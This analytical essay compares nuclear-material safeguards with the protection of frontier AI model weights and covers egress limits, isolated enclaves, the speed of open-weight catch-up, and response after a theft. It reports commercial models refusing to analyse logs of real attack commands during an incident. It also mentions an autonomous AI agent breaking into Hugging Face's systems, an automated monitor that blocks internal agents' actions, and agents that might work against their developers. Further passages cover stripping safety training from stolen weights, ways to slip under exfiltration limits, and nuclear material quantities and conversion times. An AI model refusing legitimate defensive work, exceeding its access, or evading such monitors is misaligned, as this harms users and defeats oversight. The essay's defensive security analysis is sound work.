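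Anthropic can't screen AI agents with a disclosure form, so an automated monitor checks every action of its internal agents before the action takes effect. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Software therefore does most of the checking, and these figures don't show how many harmful actions it missed.

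Labs should also be careful about using agents for dual authorisation. Two copies of the same model may share the same flaw, so an attacker who can deceive one can probably deceive the other. Letting one agent approve another's request would add little security, so one of the approvers should be human. The draft SL5 Standard's requirement for a custodian has this effect, although the draft does not yet include measures specifically for AI models that work against their developers.

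### Misusing a model without taking its weights

People can misuse a model even when its weights are well protected. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor. Someone with such access can send the model prompts and keep the answers, which is dangerous if the model is good at finding security flaws. But the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer's safeguards still apply, and access ends when the developer closes the account.

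A thief with the weights needs no account and can remove the safeguards. Anthropic quickly contained the earlier misuse by its contractors, but it could not have done the same with stolen weights.

Copying and misuse of weights call for different defences. Encrypted memory and enclaves make weights harder to copy, but they don't stop an intruder with a valid password from using the model as a paying customer would. To limit misuse, a lab has to check who its users are, monitor their requests and supervise the contractors who can reach the model. An agreement on weight security should define an incident precisely. If members report every stolen password as a theft of weights, they will not know how often weights have been taken, but if they report only stolen files, they will miss intrusions that could have led to a theft.

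### What the restrictions cost researchers

The draft SL5 Standard would slow research, most clearly by banning interactive coding inside the enclave. Researchers often run a few lines of code, look at the result and try again. People who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights to do this. Under the draft, they would have to submit each program for testing and signing before running it.

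Suppose a researcher tries a new version every ten minutes, or 48 times in an eight-hour day. If approval takes two hours and the researcher has to wait for each result, they can try only four. The approval time is invented, and a researcher could prepare several versions at once, but the example shows why a lab would want to automate most of the testing. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the overall loss of speed, but they try to limit it by keeping the enclaves small and allowing faster work on the rest of the isolated network.

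Training one model at several sites would be even harder. The enclaves may not connect to each other directly, so staff would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks. One speculative option in the draft is for each site to train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether network links could ever be secure enough to replace the disks.

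In the 2025 talk, Thiergart also warned that separating information as strictly as US secret programmes usually do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' laptops, and listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. The later draft assumes that it can, at least inside the lab, but it is uncertain whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. According to MATS, a research training programme, her team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. Tests in them could replace some of the guesses about lost speed with measurements.

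Another open question is who would certify the finished site. The draft lets the lab's own security chief do it, and Thiergart and colleagues ask how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to approve its own site, so members of an agreement would probably want someone else to check.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI's delivery of its o3 model weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, is the closest example of weights being handled like material in a vault. The laboratory already had guarded buildings and staff with security clearances. It also has a limited group of users, whereas a commercial service has to accept requests from millions of people over the internet.

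Even at Los Alamos, the weights are useful only when someone loads them into a computer and runs them. OpenAI also kept its own copies and sold access to o3, so a thief could look for the same weights in a commercial data centre instead. Unlike moving plutonium to a better vault, putting a copy of the weights in a secure facility leaves the original as easy to steal as before.

Vaulted handling would protect a model much better if every copy were kept that way. That might suit a model that a government wants for a few sensitive tasks, or one that its developer considers too dangerous to sell. Nevo suggests that small secure facilities could take in models whose importance becomes clear only after training. The developer would then have to delete its other copies or protect them equally well, and give up most of the income from the model.

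## Slowing removal through mass and file size

Some security researchers think the large file size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. RAND assumes that the size of these models, which reaches terabytes and should keep growing, makes stealing them "easier to monitor or prevent". However, a large file is slow to copy only if its owner limits the speed of the connection. Mass does little to protect plutonium either, since a thief can carry enough for a bomb quite easily.

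### The bulk of fissile material

Plutonium metal in its densest form weighs 19.8 g per cubic centimetre, so the 8 kg defined as a significant quantity fills about 0.4 litres, a little more than a soft-drink can. Category I begins at 2 kg of plutonium, which fills a tenth of a litre. For uranium enriched to 90 per cent, a significant quantity is nearly 28 kg of metal, or about 1.5 litres.

Bulk protects some nuclear material. At 5 per cent enrichment, it takes 1,500 kg of uranium to hold a significant quantity, which is 75 kg of uranium-235. A single fuel assembly for a large power reactor weighs several hundred kilograms, so a thief would need lifting equipment and a lorry. But low-enriched fuel is also harder to turn into a bomb than the material that states guard most strictly. That material is easy to carry, and bulk was never the main barrier to stealing it.

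### Detecting material at the exit

Guards have a better chance of catching a thief because fissile material is radioactive. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, and plutonium also emits neutrons. Everyone who leaves the area has to walk through a portal monitor, a doorway fitted with radiation detectors. The monitor sounds an alarm if the radiation it measures differs too much from the natural background.

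Suppose the detectors register an average of 400 counts from the background while one person walks through. The count varies randomly, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20. If the operator sets the alarm at 480 counts, four standard deviations above the average, it will go off by mistake about three times in 100,000 passages. An object that adds 80 counts will set it off about half the time, and one that adds 160 will almost always set it off. If each person stands in the doorway four times as long, the background rises to 1,600 counts but the standard deviation only doubles to 40, so the monitor can detect a source half as strong with the same rate of false alarms.

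Shielding weakens the radiation but adds detectable metal and weight, so operators combine portal monitors with metal detectors and searches of bags and vehicles. These other checks matter more for detecting highly enriched uranium, because it emits weaker gamma rays than plutonium and very few neutrons.

### How long a large file takes to copy

A file gives off no radiation, but sending it over a network takes time:

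transfer time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4, the example in the previous section, take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Transferring the whole file takes 14 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary in a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also says that copying terabytes of weights would be trivial for someone with "unthrottled access". At 100 megabits per second the transfer takes 23 hours, and at 1 megabit per second it takes 97 days.

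The size of the file also depends on the number format. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but they can round it to 8 or 4 bits to save memory:

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 TB | 28 minutes | 47 hours | 194 days |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 23 hours | 97 days |
| 4 | 525 GB | 7 minutes | 12 hours | 49 days |

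Rounding a model's weights usually makes it somewhat less accurate, but a thief may accept that. A lab should therefore base its calculations on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing, even if its own file is four times larger. Nobody can similarly shrink 8 kg of plutonium to 2 kg that works nearly as well.

### The egress limit as a portal monitor

An egress limit is the closest counterpart to a portal monitor. All data leaving the machines that hold the weights passes through a checkpoint, which caps the transfer speed and can raise an alarm when the volume is unusual. A portal monitor responds to the material itself, but an egress limit only measures the quantity of data. An encrypted weight file looks like any other encrypted data, so the checkpoint can't distinguish it from a large batch of customer records. Unlike a portal monitor, though, the cap slows a thief down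 even if nobody is watching.

Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than the other main controls it describes, many of which follow established practice elsewhere. The system can block unusual traffic that might be a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. To develop the limits, it first had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it to detect and respond to intrusions. It did not say how low the limits were, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

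The egress limits were still in use in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic put them first in a list of ten notable controls and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. This is a more modest claim than the goal it set in 2025. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, says the August report again lists ten controls but blacks out caveats on six without identifying which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide the caveats from thieves, but readers cannot tell whether the egress limits have an important gap.

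Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections. RAND requires such a network at SL5 for all weights except those in production use. Its transfer rules would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little effort into giving the prototypes physical security to match.

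RAND's experts disagreed about limiting the output of systems that can read the weights. Some called it incredibly useful and thought labs could do it without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different systems, because the effects depend heavily on what a system has to send and where the lab places the limit.

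### Where to place the limit and how low to set it

A lab can choose its limit as a nuclear operator chooses its barriers, by how long they have to delay a thief:

highest safe speed = file size ÷ time needed to notice and stop the transfer

If the lab needs three days to detect an intruder, the limit on outbound transfers for a 1.05-terabyte file is about 32 megabits per second, or 16 if a thief could use the 4-bit version. If detection might take a year, the limits fall to about 0.27 and 0.13 megabits per second. These limits depend heavily on the lab's estimate of how quickly it would detect an intruder, and RAND's finding that advanced intruders stay hidden for years suggests that the lab should not be optimistic.

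Customers' answers have to leave through the same checkpoint. Suppose a service sends out a million tokens of text per second, at about four bytes each. A single limit at the edge of the company's network would then have to allow at least 32 megabits per second, and a thief using all of that capacity would have the file in three days. But if 1,000 servers share the work equally, each needs only 32 kilobits per second, and a copy leaving through one of them would take more than eight years. The limit therefore works much better close to the machines that hold the weights. The lab should also add up the traffic from all of them, since an intruder may control more than one.

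A model that produces video needs far more capacity than one that produces text, so a limit designed for text would make it unusable. This may explain part of the disagreement among RAND's experts. A lab could run video models on separate machines, so that their higher limit does not apply to its most dangerous text models.

Separate equipment should enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls a server could switch off a limit in the server's software. Every site that holds the weights also needs an egress limit. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed. In 2025 the company required outside partners to have "equivalent" security controls. Its examples, such as audit logs and penetration testing, did not include egress limits, although the list was not meant to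 be complete.

Nuclear operators test a portal monitor by carrying a small radioactive source through it. A lab can run a similar test by trying to send out a harmless file as large as the weights. RAND's SL4 measures include automated and manual attempts to take the weights out.

### Exceptions for backups and new models

A lab sometimes has to move the whole file, for example to install a new model in another data centre or to make a backup. This would take months with a limit of 1 megabit per second, so the lab needs a faster route or a way to lift the limit, and a thief could use either. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had to reduce the exceptions to its security controls and the ways of bypassing them.

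The company's rule for access to weights is a good model for deciding who may lift the limit. An employee has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, a second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. For a large transfer, the approval should also be limited to one file and one destination, and the approver should not be on the team waiting for the file. RAND's SL5 is stricter and bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service.

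A lab needs less bandwidth out of the protected area if it keeps its backups inside. If it wants a copy elsewhere in case of fire, it can encrypt the file, send it by an approved route and store the key separately. The second site has to be as secure as the first. Anthropic uses technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

Ordinary answers are harder to control because the model has to send them out constantly, and a thief could try to hide stolen data among them. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the outputs, but a reliable check should also make it harder to disguise stolen data as answers. It would not stop someone from training another model on genuine answers, which is a separate way to copy a model's capability.

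### Ways around the limit

Compression makes the file smaller than the lab expects, and better methods may appear after the lab has set its limit, so the lab should repeat its calculation whenever a smaller version of the model becomes practical.

A patient thief could also stay below the alarm threshold, as Smirnov did at Luch. Spread over a year, 1.05 terabytes is 2.9 gigabytes a day, or about 0.3 per cent of the traffic of a lab that sends out a terabyte daily. A low limit on outbound traffic helps because small amounts stand out more when there is less other traffic. The lab can also keep a running total for each machine over many months, which would reveal a steady excess too small to notice on any single day. The most patient attackers are foreign intelligence services and well-placed insiders, and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop either.

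Someone who removes a disk avoids the network limit. A drive small enough for a shirt pocket can hold the 1.05-terabyte file, takes up far less space than 8 kg of plutonium and will not set off a radiation detector. Labs have to rely on guards, locked equipment, searches and disk encryption instead. AI Frontiers describes US government facilities for secret material where staff may not bring phones, USB drives or fitness trackers into certain zones. RAND includes routine, rigorous device inspections in SL5. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals because it was building more of its own.

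### After the alarm

Guards who stop a thief at a portal monitor recover the plutonium, but a lab that cuts the connection after a third of a weight file has been copied out cannot get that third back. Part of a weight file will not normally work as a model, so stopping the transfer in time still prevents most of the harm. But the original is still on the lab's servers, and the thief can come back for the rest unless the lab finds out how they got in.

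Plutonium is just as heavy after it is stolen, but a weight file is slow to move only while the owner can limit how fast data leaves its network. A thief who needs 97 days to get a complete copy past that limit could make another on their own network in 14 minutes. File size can give a lab time to detect the first theft, but it does little to slow the model's spread afterwards.

Labs that want a common rule should agree on a minimum time, say 60 days, for a complete copy of a model's weights to leave by any network route. A common limit on transfer speed would give labs with smaller models less time, and it would protect every lab less as compression improved. Each lab could calculate its own speed limit from the agreed time and the size of the smallest useful version of its model. It could show that limit to a trusted reviewer without publishing it, since a thief who knew the limit could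 keep their traffic below it.

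## The time between a theft and its use

A thief who has carried plutonium past the portal monitor, or copied a whole weight file past the egress limit, cannot do much harm with it until someone builds the plutonium into a bomb or gets the model running on suitable chips. The owner and the authorities can use the time this takes if they know about the theft.

### From fissile material to a bomb

Most stolen fissile material would need further work before it could go into a weapon. The thief would have to turn it into metal, shape the metal into components, and fit them into a device whose other parts are ready. The IAEA calls the time needed to get from the starting material to finished metal components the conversion time. The table shows the estimated conversion times from the agency's 2022 glossary and its older goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards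 for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these goals with the conversion times.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal quoted in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures, such as plutonium oxide or fresh MOX | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
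| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

These times assume that the state already has all the necessary facilities, has tested its processes (for example by making dummy components from a substitute material), and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the device. Cochran thinks the figure for metal is reasonable. He estimates that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in July 1945, when the rest of the bomb was ready.

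A terrorist group would have made few of these preparations. It would have to find specialists, equipment and a place to work, and hide them all from the police. The IAEA's figures therefore don't show how long a group would take, or whether it would succeed. Smirnov, the engineer who stole uranium from Luch, never tried to build a weapon and was only looking for a buyer.

### How conversion times set a deadline

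To prevent a bomb, inspectors have to detect the loss before the conversion is finished, and governments then need time to act:

time left to respond = time the thief needs − time the owner takes to notice

Suppose inspectors check a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and never miss a loss. If a state takes the metal on a random day, the next check has only a 23 per cent chance of coming within 7 days and a 33 per cent chance of coming within 10. A state that plans ahead would take the metal just after a check and could finish the components long before the next one.

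Cochran finds it puzzling that the goal for metal is a month when the conversion takes 7 to 10 days. He also argues that both periods are far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would need time to report to the agency's board, and the board to the UN Security Council. A shortage of money and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. The agency now plans its inspections state by state, but a government that learns of a diversion a week before the components are ready still has little time to negotiate.

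The chances of stopping a thief are better when the thief is not a state. Police can start a search within hours, and a group that needs months to find specialists and equipment has to keep the material hidden throughout. Each person it approaches may inform on it. If the police recover all the material, the group can't build a bomb, even if its workshop is ready.

### From stolen weights to a working model

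Weights have no official conversion times, but the steps are well known because anyone who runs an open-weight model has to take most of them:

1. Obtain enough accelerators to hold one copy of the model, usually in one or two servers.
2. Get serving software working that matches the model's design.
3. Load the file into the accelerators' memory.
4. Remove the safety training, if the thief wants answers that the model would refuse to give.

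Loading the weights is the quickest step. A good solid-state drive reads about 5 gigabytes a second, so the 1.05-terabyte file from the earlier example would load in three and a half minutes. A criminal group may need days or weeks to rent or buy the hardware, while a state with its own data centres already has it.

The software is likely to give a thief the most trouble when the model is secret. Developers of open-weight models usually publish instructions and code, but a thief who has only a secret model's weights has to work out its design. RAND thought a thief might be able to do this from the weights themselves. A thief might also take the code in the same break-in. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that employees with access to OpenAI's code could also look up how the company had built many of its projects. A lab can therefore gain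 time by letting fewer people read its serving code and design documents and by storing them separately from the weights.

Safety training is a weak obstacle for someone who has the weights. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. He sells protection against such problems, but a Hugging Face search supports his claim, finding more than 8,000 models under the usual term for these versions. Some thieves could avoid having to remove the refusals themselves. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, researchers inside the labs often test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public versions' guardrails. A lab should guard these variants at least as well as the model it sells.

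Hugging Face showed in July 2026 that an outsider can put someone else's model to serious work during an emergency. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, and the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company then completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. A thief with an undocumented model would probably need longer, because Hugging Face had skilled staff and a model designed for others to run. But the leaked Mistral model described earlier was not meant for the public, and strangers still got it running well enough to recognise its style.

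### How far "immediately usable" is true

A well-prepared state could use stolen weights almost immediately. If its engineers have practised on open-weight models and have the serving code, they might get the model's first answers within hours of receiving the complete file. Without the code, they might need days or weeks. These times are estimates, since no government has published an account of running a stolen frontier model.

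Thieves can prepare by practising on a published model, just as they can by making dummy bomb components. The best-prepared thieves could therefore use stolen weights only about a week sooner than stolen plutonium metal. The difference is much larger for everyone else, because many companies and universities already have staff who can run a large open-weight model, whereas very few organisations can make nuclear weapon components.

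Getting the first answers also differs from using a model on the scale of a frontier lab. One copy on 16 accelerators can serve several tasks at once. Suppose it can run 50 agents. A thief who wanted 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had at work on its main internal platform in August 2026, would then need 600 copies and 9,600 accelerators:

| | One copy | 600 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work | 50 | 30,000 |
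| Accelerators | 16 | 9,600 |
| Cost per 30 days at $5.60 per accelerator-hour | About $65,000 | About $39 million |
| Power for the accelerators alone, at 0.7 kW each | 11 kW | 6.7 MW |

The totals are rough because they combine the hourly price used earlier for the cost of training GPT-4 with an invented number of agents per copy. A well-funded gang could afford the computing power in the first column, but the second column requires a data centre, which is expensive and hard to hide. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs more computing power for each additional agent.

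The delay also depends on the kind of harm. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself once it is connected to the internet. To cause physical harm, it usually needs people who will follow its advice, obtain materials and do practical work that may fail. A thief who gets a model running may be able to attack computers within a week but be months away from making a weapon, if they can make one at all.

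### Three thieves with the same file

The table applies this to three kinds of thief who each have the complete file of a frontier model. The times are judgements based on the steps above.

| Thief | Computing power | Time to first useful work | Likely uses | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state with a large AI industry | Its own data centres | Hours to weeks | Spying, cyberattacks, military work, AI research | Chips used for the stolen model are not available for its own models |
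| A criminal group | A few rented or bought servers | Days to weeks | Fraud, break-ins and extortion; selling access | Money, and suppliers who may notice |
| A small terrorist cell | One server at most | Weeks, or never | Advice on planning attacks or making weapons | Skilled people, materials and practical work |

A state gains the most from stealing a model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that China's military would probably use stolen models, because it already uses American open-source ones. It adds that stolen models could also help Chinese hackers find unknown flaws in software and help Chinese developers build their next models. The help to developers could last longest, because they would keep what they had learned after the stolen model was out of date.

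The cell gains least from the file itself, but it may not need the file. If a criminal group ran the model and sold access, the cell would need only an internet connection and some money. A seller of plutonium has to hand over the material and has less afterwards, whereas a seller of model access keeps the weights and can serve as many customers as its servers can handle. Governments planning for theft should therefore not assume that the thief's own skills limit what others will do with the model.

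### Why searching for the file achieves little

Seizing a stolen copy of the weights does not rule out another copy elsewhere. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the police cannot search its computers.

An investigation is still worthwhile because it may identify the thief, show who else received the file and reveal whether the thief also has the serving code. It may also lead to arrests before a criminal group finds buyers. But a response plan aimed mainly at recovering the file would use up the first days, when other measures can do more good.

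*AI Emergency Preparedness* concludes that a government has few options once weights have spread, because nobody can "unrelease" them. It therefore recommends that governments put most of their effort into preventing theft, for instance by watching for signs that a foreign state is planning one. That is the right priority, but the paper understates what governments can still do after a theft. A stolen model does harm over weeks and months of use, unlike a bomb, which can do its full damage in a moment. A warning can therefore still prevent some of the harm even if it comes after the thief has the model running.

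### What the owner can do

The owner should first stop any ongoing transfer and close the thief's way in. It should then tell the government which version of the model was stolen, what that version can do without safeguards, how much hardware it needs, and whether the thief has the serving code. Officials need these facts to judge how many days they have before the thief can use the model. The owner should also tell other labs how the thief got in.

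Unlike the owner of stolen plutonium, a lab whose model weights are stolen still has the model. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the lab can use it to search for the same flaws as the thief and report them to the companies that can fix them. Suppose a full search of some widely used programs takes 10,000 agent-days. A thief running 50 agents would need 200 days, but a lab running 5,000 would finish in two, when the thief had covered only 1 per cent of the search.

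Software companies still have to write the fixes and their customers have to install them, which often takes much longer than finding the flaws. The thief also needs only one good flaw, and may find it on the first day. The owner can improve the odds by starting to search as soon as tests show that a new model can find such flaws, so that fixes are under way even if nobody notices the theft.

Some systems take years to replace. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In a joint statement, the agency and other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread, but leading companies urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption at once. A government could issue a similar warning after the theft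 of a model that threatened encryption, though this one did not follow a theft. The government would have to say enough to make people act without telling other attackers where to look.

### What governments can do together

Partner states can pass the warning to their own hospitals, banks and power companies, which use much of the same software. If the model gives dangerous help with biology, they can ask suppliers of hazardous materials to check orders more carefully. To take these steps, each government needs to know what the stolen model can do but does not need a copy of the file.

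They can also make computing power harder to get. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent many accelerators and look for usage that fits the stolen model. These checks would work best against a criminal group that wants to expand from one server to hundreds. They would rarely catch a thief who rents 16 accelerators among thousands of honest customers, and they would not affect servers the thief already owns. If the thief is a state, export controls on new chips may slow later growth, but the state can run the model on its existing chips from the first day. *AI Emergency Preparedness* mentions limiting China's access to computing power as an option if the two countries cannot agree on how to control dangerous AI research. As a response to theft, such limits would take effect slowly and might make the thief's government less willing to talk.

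Talking to a state that has stolen a model may still be useful, because the thief usually has its own reasons to keep the weights from terrorists and other rivals. The owner's government could demand that the thief at least guard its copy well, and threaten a stronger response if the weights spread further. The threat is credible only if the government can show who stole them.

Governments may also hope to deter theft. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents. But deterrence depends on detection. The IAEA expects its safeguards to deter states through the risk of early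 discovery, but a spy who expects to copy weights unnoticed has little reason to fear punishment.

In Gekker and colleagues' rankings, incident response plans came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. Some of the co-authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs and could profit from several of the recommendations. The high rank for cost-effectiveness is still plausible, because a plan costs much less than a secure data centre. It is less certain how well the measures in a plan would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, found that many measures to make society more resilient to AI risks were at an early stage or lacked systematic evaluation.

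Drills could provide some of the missing evidence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends regular drills, a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, and agreed triggers for starting a response. Participants could time how long a lab takes to identify the stolen version, reach the right official and warn the first software company. If these steps take ten days and a prepared thief needs two to use the model, the participants would know which steps to settle in advance. Before any theft, the lab could write the technical description of each model and the governments could agree who may receive it.

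## How long stolen plutonium and stolen weights keep their value

Plutonium that a thief hides today will still work in a bomb thousands of years from now. A stolen model goes out of date much faster, because other developers keep improving their models and some release them for anyone to download. Owners therefore have to guard weights for much less time than plutonium, although an outdated model can still be dangerous.

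### How slowly plutonium decays

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in nuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, the time in which half of any quantity decays:

amount left = starting amount × 0.5^(years ÷ 24,000)

A significant quantity of plutonium-239, 8 kg, loses about 23 g to radioactive decay in a century. After 48,000 years, 2 kg would remain, which is still enough to count as Category I material. Uranium-235 decays even more slowly, with a half-life of about 700 million years.

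Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, and it often makes up a tenth or more of the plutonium from power reactors. If 8 kg of such plutonium contains 800 g of plutonium-241, about 700 g of it will turn into americium-241 within 43 years. Americium gives off gamma rays, which make old reactor plutonium more hazardous to handle and easier to detect at an exit. But more than 7 kg of plutonium remains, and a chemical plant can remove the americium.

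The best official evidence on how plutonium ages comes from finished weapons. FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* describes the core of a weapon, or pit, as a sphere or shell of plutonium that conventional explosives compress to start the chain reaction. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and designers worried that old pits would become unreliable. In 2006, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, found that most pit types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", according to Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. The NNSA, which maintains the US stockpile, said at the time that it was already fixing the other types or had proposals to do so.

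Tests began to show some effects of ageing after 2010. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. *Nuclear Weapons*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says most US pits are at least 30 years old, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* gives their average age as about 43. Most of the pits are probably less than halfway through their useful lives.

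These lifetimes also understate how long the material stays dangerous. JASON considers a pit's life over when ageing has reduced the performance margin of a particular weapon too much. The pit is still almost entirely plutonium at that point, and someone could make it into a new component.

Fissile material therefore has to be guarded until its owner disposes of it, either by blending highly enriched uranium down or by using plutonium as reactor fuel. Both take years and cost a lot of money. The guarding has to continue through wars, bankruptcies and sometimes the collapse of the state that set it up. Much of the material that the Nunn–Lugar programme helped to secure was made before the governments that inherited it existed.

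### How quickly other developers catch up

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of nearly 16 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the trend are 14 to 15 points a year.

By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A spy who copied Astra on its release would have held a clear lead over these two companies for less than two months.

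Most thieves don't have a frontier lab of their own, so a stolen model's value to them depends on how much better it is than the best model they could download for free. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate.

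*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured hacking ability alone. On 70 short tasks, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four and five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The institute considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it used few such simulations.

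Two newer measurements date from the autumn. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Source | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
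|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |

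The lag changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. It is also unclear whether the gap in hacking ability is closing. AISI's July result suggested a clear narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it had measured during most of 2025, but Barry's October figure is near the top of the July range. AISI and Barry used different tests, and either change could be noise.

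Distillation is one reason why open-weight developers catch up, and published research and the movement of staff between companies probably help as well.

### What a four-month lead is worth

A thief four months behind the frontier gains the progress that the leaders made in those four months:

gain in points = points per year × months behind ÷ 12

At 14 to 15 points a year, four months of progress is 4.7 to 5 points. If the open-weight models keep up their pace, they will match the stolen model after another four months. In the same four months, 8 kg of plutonium-239 loses less than a tenth of a gram.

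Five points is probably too low. Epoch measured the gap in points directly and found an average of 8, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That corresponds to between six and seven months of progress. Most of the difference from Epoch's four-month figure comes from how Epoch defines catching up. For that figure, it counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the difference in scores could be statistical noise. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

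Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public tests. The index leaves out unreleased models.

A model can be much further ahead in one skill than it is on average. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cybersecurity index. AISI found that open-weight models had matched closed models from February 2026 and earlier, but it cautions that this does not predict how soon they will match Mythos Preview. A thief who stole Mythos Preview on its first day might have gained a year of progress in hacking and much less in other subjects.

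Index points are also a poor measure of what the thief can do with the model. A difference of a few points may determine whether it can find a flaw in a particular bank's software at all. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a model's value rises by degrees, which is true of its average performance but may not be true of a specific task like this one. A government whose own labs have strong unreleased models may gain less from the theft than the open-weight lag suggests.

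Delaying a thief is more useful for weights than for plutonium because a stolen model's lead over open-weight models runs out. At an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, the 1.05-terabyte file from the earlier examples takes 97 days to copy. A thief who started on the day of the model's release would finish about 25 days before a typical open-weight model caught up. The same delay would not reduce the value of stolen plutonium.

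### Danger that outlasts the lead

A stolen model's relative value is the advantage it gives the thief over everyone else, which shrinks as others catch up. Its absolute danger is the harm someone could do with it. The file does not change with age, so the model keeps any ability it has to help with a weapon.

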